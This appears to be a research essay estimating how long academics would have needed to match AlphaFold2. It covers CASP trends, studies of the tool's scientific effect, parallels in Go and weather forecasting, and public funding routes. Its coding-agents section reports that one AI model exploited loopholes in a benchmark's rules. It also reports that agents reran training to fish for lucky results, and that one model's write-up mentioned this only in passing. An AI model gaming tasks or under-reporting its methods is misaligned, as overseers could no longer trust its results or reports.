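| Same conversation | His friend | About two years | Not stated |
| July 2021 | AlQuraishi | At least five to six years | The full AlphaFold2 paper |

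The 2018 forecast implies a delay of roughly seven to nine years. AlQuraishi did not publish that part at the time and recalled it later in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. He had also expected a median error of 4 Å by 2022, and the runner-up's results in 2020 suggested to him that this would have been about right. AlphaFold2's median error was 1.6 Å by his count. So he seems to have predicted the rest of the field's progress well and been wrong only about DeepMind. But he made the forecast after seeing the first AlphaFold, so it already included progress that DeepMind had prompted.

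The estimate of five to six years is the best informed, because AlQuraishi made it after he had reviewed the paper and knew what the system contained. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* he says he had dropped his earlier estimate of ten years when his friend disagreed, thinking he might have been too harsh on academics. After reading the paper, he moved partway back toward ten. He was judging when academic work would have "added up to AlphaFold2". A system with fewer new ideas could have been as accurate, since DeepMind's ablations show that several components could substitute for one another.

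For his friend's estimate of two years to be right, academics would have had to work as fast as DeepMind, which took about that long to get from the first AlphaFold to the second. The whole project took longer: four years by AlQuraishi's count, and "about five or six years' worth of work" before CASP14 according to Hassabis in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*.

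Baker's recollections also suggest a longer delay, though he gives no estimate. In *David Baker*, a Nobel Prize interview about the 2024 award, he says his group had worked on physically based methods for many years, and calls AlphaFold2 "a wake up call for me to the power of deep learning". His laboratory had already built trRosetta around a neural network in 2019, so this account can't be complete. Still, if the leader of the strongest academic group needed AlphaFold2 to show him how far deep learning could go, his group would probably have invested less in deep learning without DeepMind.

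### Extending the CASP scores

Another way to estimate the delay is to extend the trend in academic scores. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that the winner's average GDT_TS rarely exceeded 40 through 2016, then rose to nearly 60 in 2018 and nearly 90 in 2020. They describe the 2018 and 2020 figures as averages over all targets, but the figures look more like scores for the hardest targets, on which AlphaFold2's median was 87.

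In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), the blogger automatic-ally draws on AlQuraishi's analysis and reports that the first AlphaFold raised the score from 40 to about 58. That was 1.8 times the usual gain between rounds, so the usual gain was about 10 points. The runner-up gained roughly that much, so it would have scored about 50. Lupas and colleagues report that in 2020 the second-best model of a hard target usually scored below 60.

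| Round | Best outside DeepMind | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | About 40 | Did not enter |
| CASP13 (2018) | About 50 | About 58 |
| CASP14 (2020) | Below 60 | 87 |

With rounds two years apart, the time an academic group would have needed to reach 87 is

years = 2 × (87 − starting score) / gain per round

Starting from a generous 60 in 2020 and gaining 10 points per round, this gives 2 × 27 / 10 = 5.4 years, close to AlQuraishi's final estimate. The result depends heavily on the assumed pace:

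| Assumption | Starting score | Gain per round | Delay after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics repeat the first AlphaFold's gain every round | 60 in 2020 | 18 | 3 years |
| Academics keep their pace of 2016 to 2020 | 60 in 2020 | 10 | 5.4 years |
| Half of the academic gain after 2018 was due to the first AlphaFold | 55 in 2020 | 7.5 | 8.5 years |
| The average pace from 1994 to 2016 continues | 40 in 2016 | 3.6 | About 22 years |

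The 22-year figure assumes that scores started from zero in 1994, but even random models score about 20. It mainly shows that long trends can mislead, because it gives almost no weight to the arrival of deep learning.

The 8.5-year figure needs a closer look because the best academic entries in 2020 descended from trRosetta, which took its general scheme from the first AlphaFold. Without DeepMind, those entries would not have existed in the same form. AlQuraishi himself thinks the fair measure of academic progress is the improvement from Rosetta at CASP13 to trRosetta at CASP14, and that even this was largely due to the first AlphaFold.

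DeepMind also affected academic hiring. Hill and Stein cite a study by Gabriel Cavalli, who found that laboratories run by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold by recruiting more computer scientists. Nobody has measured how much of the academic gain after 2018 came from such effects, and the figure of one-half in the table is only an illustration.

Other considerations suggest a shorter delay. The CASP14 organisers found that year's targets harder than those of earlier rounds, so the academic scores understate the improvement since 2018. Hardware and general-purpose deep learning methods would also have kept improving without DeepMind's protein work. And GDT_TS may not rise at a steady rate. A model that scores 60 has the overall shape right, and one good idea could fix most of the remaining errors, or they could persist after many.

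AlphaFold2 broke the trend, which makes any extrapolation less reliable. In a 2021 argument about the pace of AI progress, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden advances, named AlphaFold2 as one of several developments that had caught gradualists unprepared. Paul Christiano, who expects smoother progress, replied that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had not surprised him and that the language model GPT-3 fitted his expectations better than Yudkowsky's.

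*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* continued the argument. Carl Shulman sided with Christiano, holding that software rarely makes ten years of progress in one. He also noted that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software before its program beat the best players. On the rough figures above, AlphaFold2 gained 29 points in two years when 10 was normal. That is nearly six years of progress in two, a large jump but smaller than Shulman's example. If it came from a similar increase in effort, the delay without DeepMind would have depended mainly on when somebody else made a comparable investment.

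### The argument for a short delay

Someone who thinks DeepMind saved the field only two or three years needs four claims to hold:

1. The main ideas were already in circulation by 2020.
2. A group outside DeepMind could have obtained the necessary resources.
3. Some group would have combined the ideas.
4. It would have succeeded soon.

There is good evidence that many of the ideas were in circulation. AlQuraishi's RGN and Ingraham's NEMO, the academic systems that went from sequence to coordinates in a single trained network, came out within months of each other. RGN's preprint appeared first, but NEMO was formally published first. CopulaNet and Facebook's MSA Transformer learned from raw alignments at about the same time as AlphaFold2. The SE(3)-Transformer appeared so late that DeepMind probably developed its treatment of rotations independently.

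Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. This suggests that the idea followed from what the field already knew, and that without any one discoverer it would have come only a little later. In protein structure prediction, different groups independently developed individual components of AlphaFold2, but no other entrant at CASP14 had a comparable system. The runner-up was still improving trRosetta.

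The earlier versions of these ideas also differed from DeepMind's in ways that mattered. RGN produced a structure in one pass, which took milliseconds but left no chance to correct mistakes. NEMO took about 200 small steps, imitating the physics of a molecule settling into its lowest-energy shape. AlphaFold2's structure module takes eight steps, which improve the structure without following a physical path. AlQuraishi thinks NEMO may have followed the physics too closely. A researcher who had read both earlier papers would still have had to find a useful approach between the two.

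Hindsight also makes the ideas look more obvious than they were. A researcher in 2019 would have seen AlphaFold2's precursors among many other ideas that led nowhere. Some of its parts, such as the frame-aligned point error, had no well-known precursor in the field. But a group would not have needed every part, since many were partly redundant in the ablations.

The claim that academic groups had enough resources is fairly strong for the final training run, which a university could have paid for. It is weaker for the search that led to that run, because the cost of the search is unknown. Microsoft's support for RoseTTAFold shows that academics could get computing power from companies. But DeepMind had already shown that the approach worked, and a sponsor might have been less generous two years earlier.

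It is less certain that anyone would have combined the ideas. AlQuraishi had one of the first end-to-end systems, but he wanted to predict structures from a single sequence, so he left out the alignments that made other methods accurate. He says single-sequence prediction had been the problem closest to his heart for over a decade. Baker's group had the best folding software but less experience with neural networks. Each laboratory had reasons to develop its own approach rather than merge it with a rival's.

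AlQuraishi's estimate of five to six years was for the academic community, and another company might have combined the parts sooner. Facebook had strong machine learning researchers working on protein sequence alignments, and Tencent had already entered CASP14. Drug companies were less likely to have combined the parts. After CASP13, AlQuraishi had criticised them for not investing in structure prediction, and two years later he still thought most of the exciting commercial work was at start-ups.

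AlQuraishi classes structure prediction before AlphaFold2 as a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. Specialists facing an engineering problem know what has to be done, even if the work is enormous. With a scientific problem, they don't know how to reach the answer, which "may take a year, a decade, or a century". On this view, nobody in 2020 could have known that success was two or three years away.

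But AlQuraishi also concedes that the problem turned out to be easier than specialists had thought. If so, their forecasts were too pessimistic about academics as well as DeepMind. An academic group that tried the right combination of existing methods might have improved faster than the trend, as DeepMind did.

The two-year estimate assumes that an academic group would have gained about 30 points in one CASP round, which only DeepMind has done. The ten-year estimate assumes slower progress than the 8.5-year projection, even though machine learning was improving rapidly. A delay of four to eight years seems most likely for academics, or perhaps three or four years if another large company had made a serious attempt.

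### Why RoseTTAFold took only months

Baker's group had RoseTTAFold running less than six months after DeepMind's talk, but it was building a similar, less accurate system from DeepMind's outline. Without that outline, academic groups could have needed much longer. Baek and colleagues write that they explored networks with "different combinations of these five properties", meaning the five features DeepMind had described. If each feature is either present or absent, there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The group still had to invent the details of each feature, but it knew which part of a vast range of designs to search.

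Knowing that a solution existed also helped, apart from the outline. A laboratory that knows a problem is solvable can put its best people on it and has reason to continue after repeated failures. Before CASP14, the question was whether anyone could achieve AlphaFold2's accuracy at all. Baek and colleagues say the CASP14 results raised the question of whether anyone outside a leading deep learning company could do so.

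Academics working without hints would therefore have needed at least five and a half months, and probably longer, since RoseTTAFold did not reach AlphaFold2's accuracy in that time. The speed of the work does show that academics had the engineering skill. If an academic group had come across the right outline in 2021 or 2022, it would probably have needed a year or two to turn it into an accurate system. Most of the uncertainty is about how long it would have taken to find that outline.

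### No comparison group after 2020

We cannot directly observe how long academic groups would have needed without DeepMind, because news of AlphaFold2 reached the whole field within days. From July 2021, anyone could also use DeepMind's code. The leading academic entries in later CASP rounds mostly built on AlphaFold's designs or predictions, so we cannot tell from their scores what would have happened without it.

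AlphaFold2's success also discouraged researchers from trying to solve the same problem again. AlQuraishi wrote in December 2020 that researchers in structure prediction now had to choose among "tinkering around the edges", finding a second solution, and leaving for other problems. He added that solving a problem a second way is hard to justify, especially to a journal. He advised academics to develop methods that would carry over to other molecules, and to publish between CASP rounds so that DeepMind's publicity would not overshadow their work.

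Academic researchers therefore worked faster because they learned from the news what to build, but an independent solution became less likely because the news removed much of the reward for building something different. If no independent rival had appeared by 2026, that would not show that academics would have needed more than six years, because few had much reason to try.

The CASP13 results are the last from academic groups that DeepMind's methods had not influenced, since entrants submitted their predictions before hearing DeepMind's talks. The field had only recently adopted deep networks, and its results improved by about 10 points over 2016. That single interval is very little evidence for forecasting how long academic groups would have needed.

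### What the years gained were worth

The delay matters only to the extent that scientists used the extra time. Hill and Stein tried to measure this with a natural experiment. The predictions DeepMind began releasing in July 2021 added little for proteins that already had a measured structure, but were often the first structural information available for proteins that didn't. If AlphaFold2 helped research, papers on proteins without a measured structure should have increased more.

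Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, using a database in which biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. They left out papers that report structures, so that the count would cover other kinds of research. About 8% of the proteins had a measured structure before the release. In simplified form, their model is

expected papers = exp( α + λ·U + τ_t + κ_t·U )

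where U is 1 for a protein without a measured structure and 0 otherwise. The term λ captures the lasting difference between the two groups, and τ_t captures changes from year to year that affect both. The effect of interest is κ_t, the additional change for proteins without a structure, compared with 2020. A value of 0.201 means an increase of e^0.201 − 1, or about 22%.

The economists estimate that research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers. By 2024 the increase was 35 to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which supports the comparison. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers. When the economists counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a known structure, the estimated increase fell to between 7 and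 17%.

These percentages are relative to proteins whose structures were already solved, so part of the increase may be research that moved away from those proteins. Before the release, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones, but there were far fewer of them, so the two groups received roughly similar shares of all research. If none of the 22% increase was research that moved away from solved proteins, total research on the proteins in the study would have risen by about a tenth.

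One of their examples is the work of Andrea Pauli's laboratory on fertilisation in zebrafish. The group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for another protein, Tmem81, helped them hypothesise that three sperm proteins join together to bind Bouncer. They confirmed this by experiment and published the result in 2024.

AlphaFold2 did not reduce the number of structures that laboratories measured. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study used data collected after the release, so laboratories were starting new projects as well as finishing old ones. They used the predictions to help with the new projects, including as starting models for molecular replacement in X-ray crystallography. For proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, the use of molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage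 points from just under 50%.

Hill and Stein found no corresponding increase in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and companies leave many of their tests unpublished. A shortage of promising proteins probably isn't the reason, since only about 15% of an estimated 4,500 proteins that drugs could target have an approved drug. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers first need to learn what the proteins with newly predicted structures do in disease. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder.

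In *AI in Science*, a report from the policy research group Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared scientists whose work built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists, and also with scientists who built on other recent advances in the field. They drew on 5 million publications, patents and other records, and matched researchers with similar earlier careers to make the groups more alike.

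| Outcome for those building on AlphaFold2 | Difference from other structural biology |
|---|---|
| Measured structures submitted | 45–49% more |
| Publications per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Publications per laboratory | 5.1% more (weaker evidence) |
| Likelihood that a patent cites the work | 22.6–34.2% higher |

Several of these differences were about as large for people using other recent advances. The exception was measured structures, which increased more for AlphaFold2 users. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold2, and that matching can't rule this out.

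The two studies are hard to reconcile unless some of that happened. If a third of the laboratories that measure structures had adopted AlphaFold2 and increased their output by 45%, the total would have risen by 15%. But Hill and Stein found that the overall rate stayed level or rose only slightly. The 45 to 49% figure therefore probably reflects both which laboratories used AlphaFold2 and how much it helped them.

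Google DeepMind supported the second study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the study an "independent analysis" and says it suggests that users submit over 40% more novel structures. That passage does not repeat the warning about adoption. Hill and Stein's design gives better evidence of cause and effect because it does not depend on which researchers chose to use the tool.

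If AlphaFold2's accuracy had arrived five or six years later, in 2025 or 2026, none of the effects that Hill and Stein measured through 2024 would have happened by the end of that year. A two-year delay would have meant a much smaller loss, because the increase in research was modest at first and grew over time. The measured benefit so far is mostly more basic research on neglected proteins. The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that five years may be too short to see practical applications, and that AlphaFold2 covers only a narrow part of drug development.

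Slower progress might have had some benefits. AlQuraishi thinks that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published DeepMind's ideas one by one, along with others that DeepMind never had. Some of those other ideas might have helped with problems outside protein structure, but he still would not have traded AlphaFold2 for them.

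## Who can build narrow superhuman tools

AlphaFold2 is a narrow superhuman tool, software that outperforms people at one bounded task and has no general abilities. DeepMind built it first, but several universities and companies could follow, and Baker's group came fairly close within months. The same pattern extends beyond proteins to programs that play the board game Go or forecast the weather.

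### Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. It had learned partly from records of human games. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, learned only from games against themselves, so they needed no dataset.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a board position s, the network outputs a probability P(s,a) for each possible move a and an estimate of who will win. The search then tries out continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

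Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the average estimated result of the continuations tried after that move. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability but few trials. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner and to match the search's choices, which are usually better than the network's own. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

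Most of the computing goes into generating games. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for this and trained on Go for about 13 days, according to DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science*. That is about 1.6 million processor-hours, roughly 46 times as many as AlphaFold2's final run used, though on an older and quite different chip.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, started Leela Zero, a public copy of AlphaGo Zero, within weeks of DeepMind's paper. He estimated that repeating the training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to generate games on their home computers. Leela Zero was stronger than professional players by 2018. That year Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, won all twenty of its games against top professionals.

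KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was far cheaper. Wu worked at the trading firm Jane Street, which supplied the hardware.

| Program | Builder | Processors | Duration | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | 5,000 TPUs, for the games alone | 13 days | About 1,560,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 GPUs | About two weeks | About 670,000 |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | Home computers | From late 2017, for several years | Unknown |
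| KataGo | David Wu | Fewer than 30 GPUs | 19 days | Under 13,700 |

After those 19 days, KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had used about fifty times as much computation. In his paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu credits many separate improvements. For example, KataGo searches deeply on only some of its moves and plays the others quickly, so it finishes more games in the same time. It also learns to predict which player will own each of the board's 361 points at the end, which gives it much more information about each game than the result alone. At $1 to $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost at most about $41,000.

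Go fits the protein pattern well. A company succeeded first, using a great deal of hardware. Outsiders then built their own systems from its published description, and one of these, KataGo, later overtook the early systems for much less money. As with proteins, academics had supplied important ideas, including the kind of search AlphaGo used, which dates from 2006. But in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot, and a strong amateur then used the same method to beat it.

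### Weather forecasting

Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. GraphCast, which DeepMind described in a preprint in December 2022, learned from 39 years of past weather instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the change over the next six hours:

x(t + 6h) = x(t) + f( x(t), x(t − 6h) )

Here x is a list of temperatures, winds and other quantities at about a million points around the globe, and f is the network. Feeding the result back in forty times gives a ten-day forecast. GraphCast did better on about 90% of 1,380 measures than the best physics-based forecast, which came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a public body funded by its member states.

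Unlike AlphaFold2 in 2020, GraphCast had several close rivals. In February 2022, Ryan Keisler published a single-author paper on a network with the same basic design as GraphCast. Its forecasts, on a coarser grid, were roughly comparable to those of physics-based models. NVIDIA, a US national laboratory and several universities jointly published a learned forecasting system the same month. Huawei's Pangu-Weather came out a month before GraphCast and also beat ECMWF's physical model on many measures. Fudan University in Shanghai followed with FuXi in 2023.

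| System | Builder | Training hardware and time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's network | One researcher | 1 A100, 5.5 days | About 130 |
| GraphCast | DeepMind | 32 TPU v4 chips, about four weeks | About 21,500 |
| AIFS | ECMWF | 64 A100s, about a week | About 10,800 |

ECMWF put an experimental version of its own system, AIFS, online in October 2023 and began running it as a regular service in February 2025. The US weather agency NOAA built the AI forecasting system it introduced in December 2025 by taking GraphCast's parameters and training them further on its own data. The University of Cambridge and its partners published Aardvark in 2025. It forecasts directly from raw observations, which GraphCast cannot do because it needs a starting state that a conventional weather centre has already computed.

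The pattern therefore holds for following the first system, which was quick and affordable in all three fields, but not for being first. If DeepMind had never worked on weather, Huawei's system would still have existed, and ECMWF would probably have had a learned forecast at about the same time.

One reason is that ECMWF already had a supercomputer and the permanent software engineers that AlQuraishi thought universities lacked. It had also produced ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which nearly all these systems train. Another reason may be that by 2022 AlphaFold2 had shown that deep learning could solve a hard scientific problem, which made it less risky for other companies and public bodies to try.

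### Conditions that few problems meet

Protein structure prediction had a large public dataset, an agreed score and a bounded task. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi writes that by the late 2010s the remaining difficulty was almost entirely in machine learning, DeepMind's speciality. He thought science almost never offers a problem this well defined. Go has similar advantages, because the rules decide who won and the program can generate as many games as it needs. In weather forecasting, each day's weather tests the previous forecasts.

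AlQuraishi went on to consider which problems DeepMind might attack next, and most of them lacked at least one condition:

| Problem | What was missing in 2020 |
|---|---|
| How a drug-like molecule binds to a protein | Representative data; much of what exists belongs to companies |
| What a protein does | An agreed definition of function |
| How a protein folds over time | Experimental data and a clear measure of success |

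He expected protein complexes to be easier, although there were only about a tenth as many structures to learn from, and AlphaFold-Multimer confirmed this within a year. Predicting binding has proved harder. AlphaFold3 predicts how proteins interact with drug molecules, but in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026), CASP co-founder John Moult still counts binding among the unsolved problems, along with the way many proteins switch between several shapes as they work.

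Someone has to do the work of making a problem well defined, as protein scientists did with the PDB and CASP. AlQuraishi calls DeepMind's way of working "great for answering questions but not for asking them", and he considers finding the right question the interesting part of most biology. A university that can't afford to build the first model may still do the work that makes a problem solvable.

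### What narrow tools take from the AI industry

Researchers developed almost all of the methods in these tools for other purposes. AlphaFold2's attention layers come from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 to translate text. Part of its training, restoring hidden letters, resembles how Google trained the language model BERT. AlphaZero, the first AlphaFold and trRosetta use residual networks, which Microsoft researchers developed to recognise images.

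The same is true of the tools around the network. Google designed TPUs for its own services, and GPUs began as hardware for video games. The free software came mainly from Google and Facebook. Academic groups also relied on free help from companies, such as cloud time from Microsoft for RoseTTAFold and engineers from NVIDIA for OpenFold.

This dependence matters for proposals to build narrow tools instead of general AI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes prohibiting systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and developing powerful tools that people can control. Among other limits, he would cap training at 10²⁷ operations. AlphaFold2's final training run used at most 1/130,000 of that.

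AlphaFold2 is good evidence that narrow superhuman tools don't need frontier general models. Its design was complete by mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and none of its parts required a chatbot or an autonomous agent. But it relied on chips, software and network designs that a large industry was developing for other purposes. A ban on general AI would leave the existing designs and software in place, though it might reduce investment in better chips.

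DeepMind's founders wanted to build general intelligence, and Go and proteins were demonstrations along the way. The harder objection is that without this goal, Google might not have paid a large team to work for years on a problem that brought in little revenue. Governments or charities would then have to pay for such work, and for most scientific problems they would also have to create the dataset and a way to score results.

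General models have also become useful to the scientists for whom narrow tools are meant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools like AlphaFold. They use the language models for tasks such as literature review, writing and coding, so the two kinds of software mostly complement each other. A policy that allowed only narrow tools would still deprive biologists of software they find useful.

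### The end of the AlphaFold team

In 2026 DeepMind itself moved away from narrow tools. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which relays a Financial Times report, the company had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' authors over the previous year. Some now work on projects built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and some on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Others joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors have left the company altogether.

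Jumper's moves show the competition for researchers most clearly. Earlier in 2026 he and his colleague Jonas Adler joined a group trying to improve Google's AI coding tools. In June Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic, where Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, were to join him. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that two days earlier Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, had announced that he was leaving for OpenAI.

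Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project a concrete goal. The strategy now also includes general systems that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of research. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the change. Scientific American mentions reported friction inside Google over Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold freely available, which brought prestige but little direct revenue. In August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as head of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist.

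Scientists in the field were not alarmed. Moult found the decision unsurprising because DeepMind had picked a problem where it could tell whether it had succeeded, and it had succeeded. He doubts the break-up will do serious harm, "because other people are now doing it, too". Debora Marks, whose group had folded proteins from coevolution in 2011, said she would have done the same.

Moult is probably right about the existing tools. Outside groups can run and improve them, and have built open versions of AlphaFold3. But those versions again followed DeepMind's design. If DeepMind no longer supplies designs, someone else will have to be the first to solve the problems Moult calls unsolved.

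AlQuraishi foresaw part of this in 2020. He expected DeepMind to run out of large, well-defined problems in biology, divide its people among smaller projects, and so come to resemble a set of well-funded academic groups. He also guessed that managers would resist spending heavily on the dynamics of folding once the company had won "the grand prize". He does not seem to have expected so many of the people to move to work on general AI.

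### Coding agents as engineers

Universities may now be able to use coding agents for some of their engineering. These are general-purpose models that write, run and correct programs by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

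A person-year is roughly 1,700 working hours. At the current rate, agents would reach that length after

log₂(1,700 / 27) ≈ 6 doublings, or 6 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months

which would be in the second half of 2028. The AlphaFold2 team may have put in about 38 person-years, and success half the time is not enough for unsupervised work. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues well beyond the tasks METR has tested.

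AI agents are already useful for some of the work that followed AlphaFold2. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, as the FastFold and ScaleFold teams did for AlphaFold2. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because both groups had an agent, the result shows how fast agents are improving, not how much time they save over working without one.

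*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on the similar problem of training a small image recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU. Fable 5 contributed new ideas, while the other two mostly adjusted settings. Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the rules.

Inventing a method is harder. Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method of training language models that matched one human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the researchers' paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to train OpenFold twice to about 90% of its final accuracy. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after correcting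 for disallowed reruns and for the method slowing down training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

METR's results and Epoch's are compatible because most of METR's tasks give an agent a clear goal, whereas Epoch's required an original idea. METR also found weaknesses where judgement matters. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful.

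Epoch's results also raise doubts about whether AI agents can reproduce a published advance. Fable 5 could not reproduce the paper's full gain even when Epoch gave it the text, and neither could GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. OpenFold's builders could compare their program with DeepMind's code piece by piece, and an agent with the same kind of reference would have an easier task than the one Epoch set. Epoch's evidence all comes from one research problem, and newer models may do better.

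A small laboratory would also have to check the agents' reports. Owen and Bye found that both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance improvements. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. This is less of a risk for protein researchers than for most others, because an agent can't improve its score this way in a blind test such as CASP or CAMEO.

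There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an AI agent training a competitive protein structure network from start to finish. The closest example involves a language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of training on a smaller OpenAI model after a rather vague instruction. Sol used OpenAI's established training system, whereas a university would first have to build its own.

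For now, agents can supply a good part of the engineering labour that AlQuraishi thought universities would find hardest to get. They are less useful to a group that wants to be first, because it still has to find the design. They may help such a group indirectly by reducing the staff time spent on each failed experiment.

### Public routes to being first

Governments have begun to provide the computing power. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource for academics. A smaller pilot began the next year with resources from agencies and companies. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA chips.

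Isambard-AI gives a sense of how much the situation has changed since 2020. If DeepMind's experiments used as much computing as the highest estimate given earlier, 43 million core-hours, they would take about 2.7 million hours on these chips at peak speed:

43 million × 61.5 / 989 ≈ 2.7 million

The figures 61.5 and 989 are the peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, of a TPU v3 core and one of the new chips. The machine provides almost 48 million chip-hours a year, so the whole search would use about 6% of that. Computing on this scale is now within reach of public science, provided somebody allocates it to a single project.

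Focused research organisations address the staffing problem with non-profit teams of full-time scientists and engineers who pursue one technical goal, typically for about five years and with a budget of tens of millions of dollars. Convergent Research, an American non-profit founded in 2021, has started several. Their approach resembles DeepMind's, which AlQuraishi called "fast and focused" and thought public funders should try on other problems, perhaps in climate science.

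A $50 million budget could have paid for AlphaFold2 if the low estimate of its experiments' cost is right, but perhaps not if the high one is. In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced a related programme, Tech Labs, with planned awards of roughly $10 million to $50 million a year per team.

In the OpenFold Consortium, companies and academics that want the same tool share the cost of building it. The consortium released a preview of OpenFold3, its open counterpart to AlphaFold3, in October 2025. Several drug companies have also arranged to train the model further on their confidential structures without revealing those structures to one another. This gets around one of the obstacles AlQuraishi saw in predicting how drugs bind. But members have so far joined to reproduce something that already worked, and they might be slower to pay for an untested idea.

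Governments can address the same obstacle by commissioning datasets. In 2025 the British government committed up to £8 million to OpenBind, a project based at the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility near Oxford. Over five years, OpenBind aims to measure some 500,000 cases of drug-like molecules binding to proteins. At Jumper's figure of $100,000 per structure, £8 million would buy only about a hundred structures. The plan is feasible because, once a laboratory can grow crystals of a protein, it can soak them in one compound after another and automate the measurements.

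Of these routes, commissioning data probably offers the best chance of making a new problem solvable. But anyone can use a public dataset to solve the problem first, including companies with more engineers, as DeepMind did with the PDB. A funder that wants a public group to be first has to pay for both the dataset and a team ready to use it.

### Withholding a risky model

Keeping a dangerous narrow model private achieves less when others can replicate it cheaply. Without AlphaFold2's parameters or code, Baker's group released a system that came fairly close to it about six and a half months after DeepMind's talk on it. Leela Zero's volunteers, working from a published paper, needed about a year. Keeping the design secret as well would probably gain more time, though news of the success alone would still help imitators. Restrictions on computing would do little to prevent training runs of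 a few thousand GPU-hours. Restricting data works better, but only for data that are not already public. The training data for Evo 2, a 2025 genome model, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but anyone who trains the model further can add them back because public databases contain many of their sequences.
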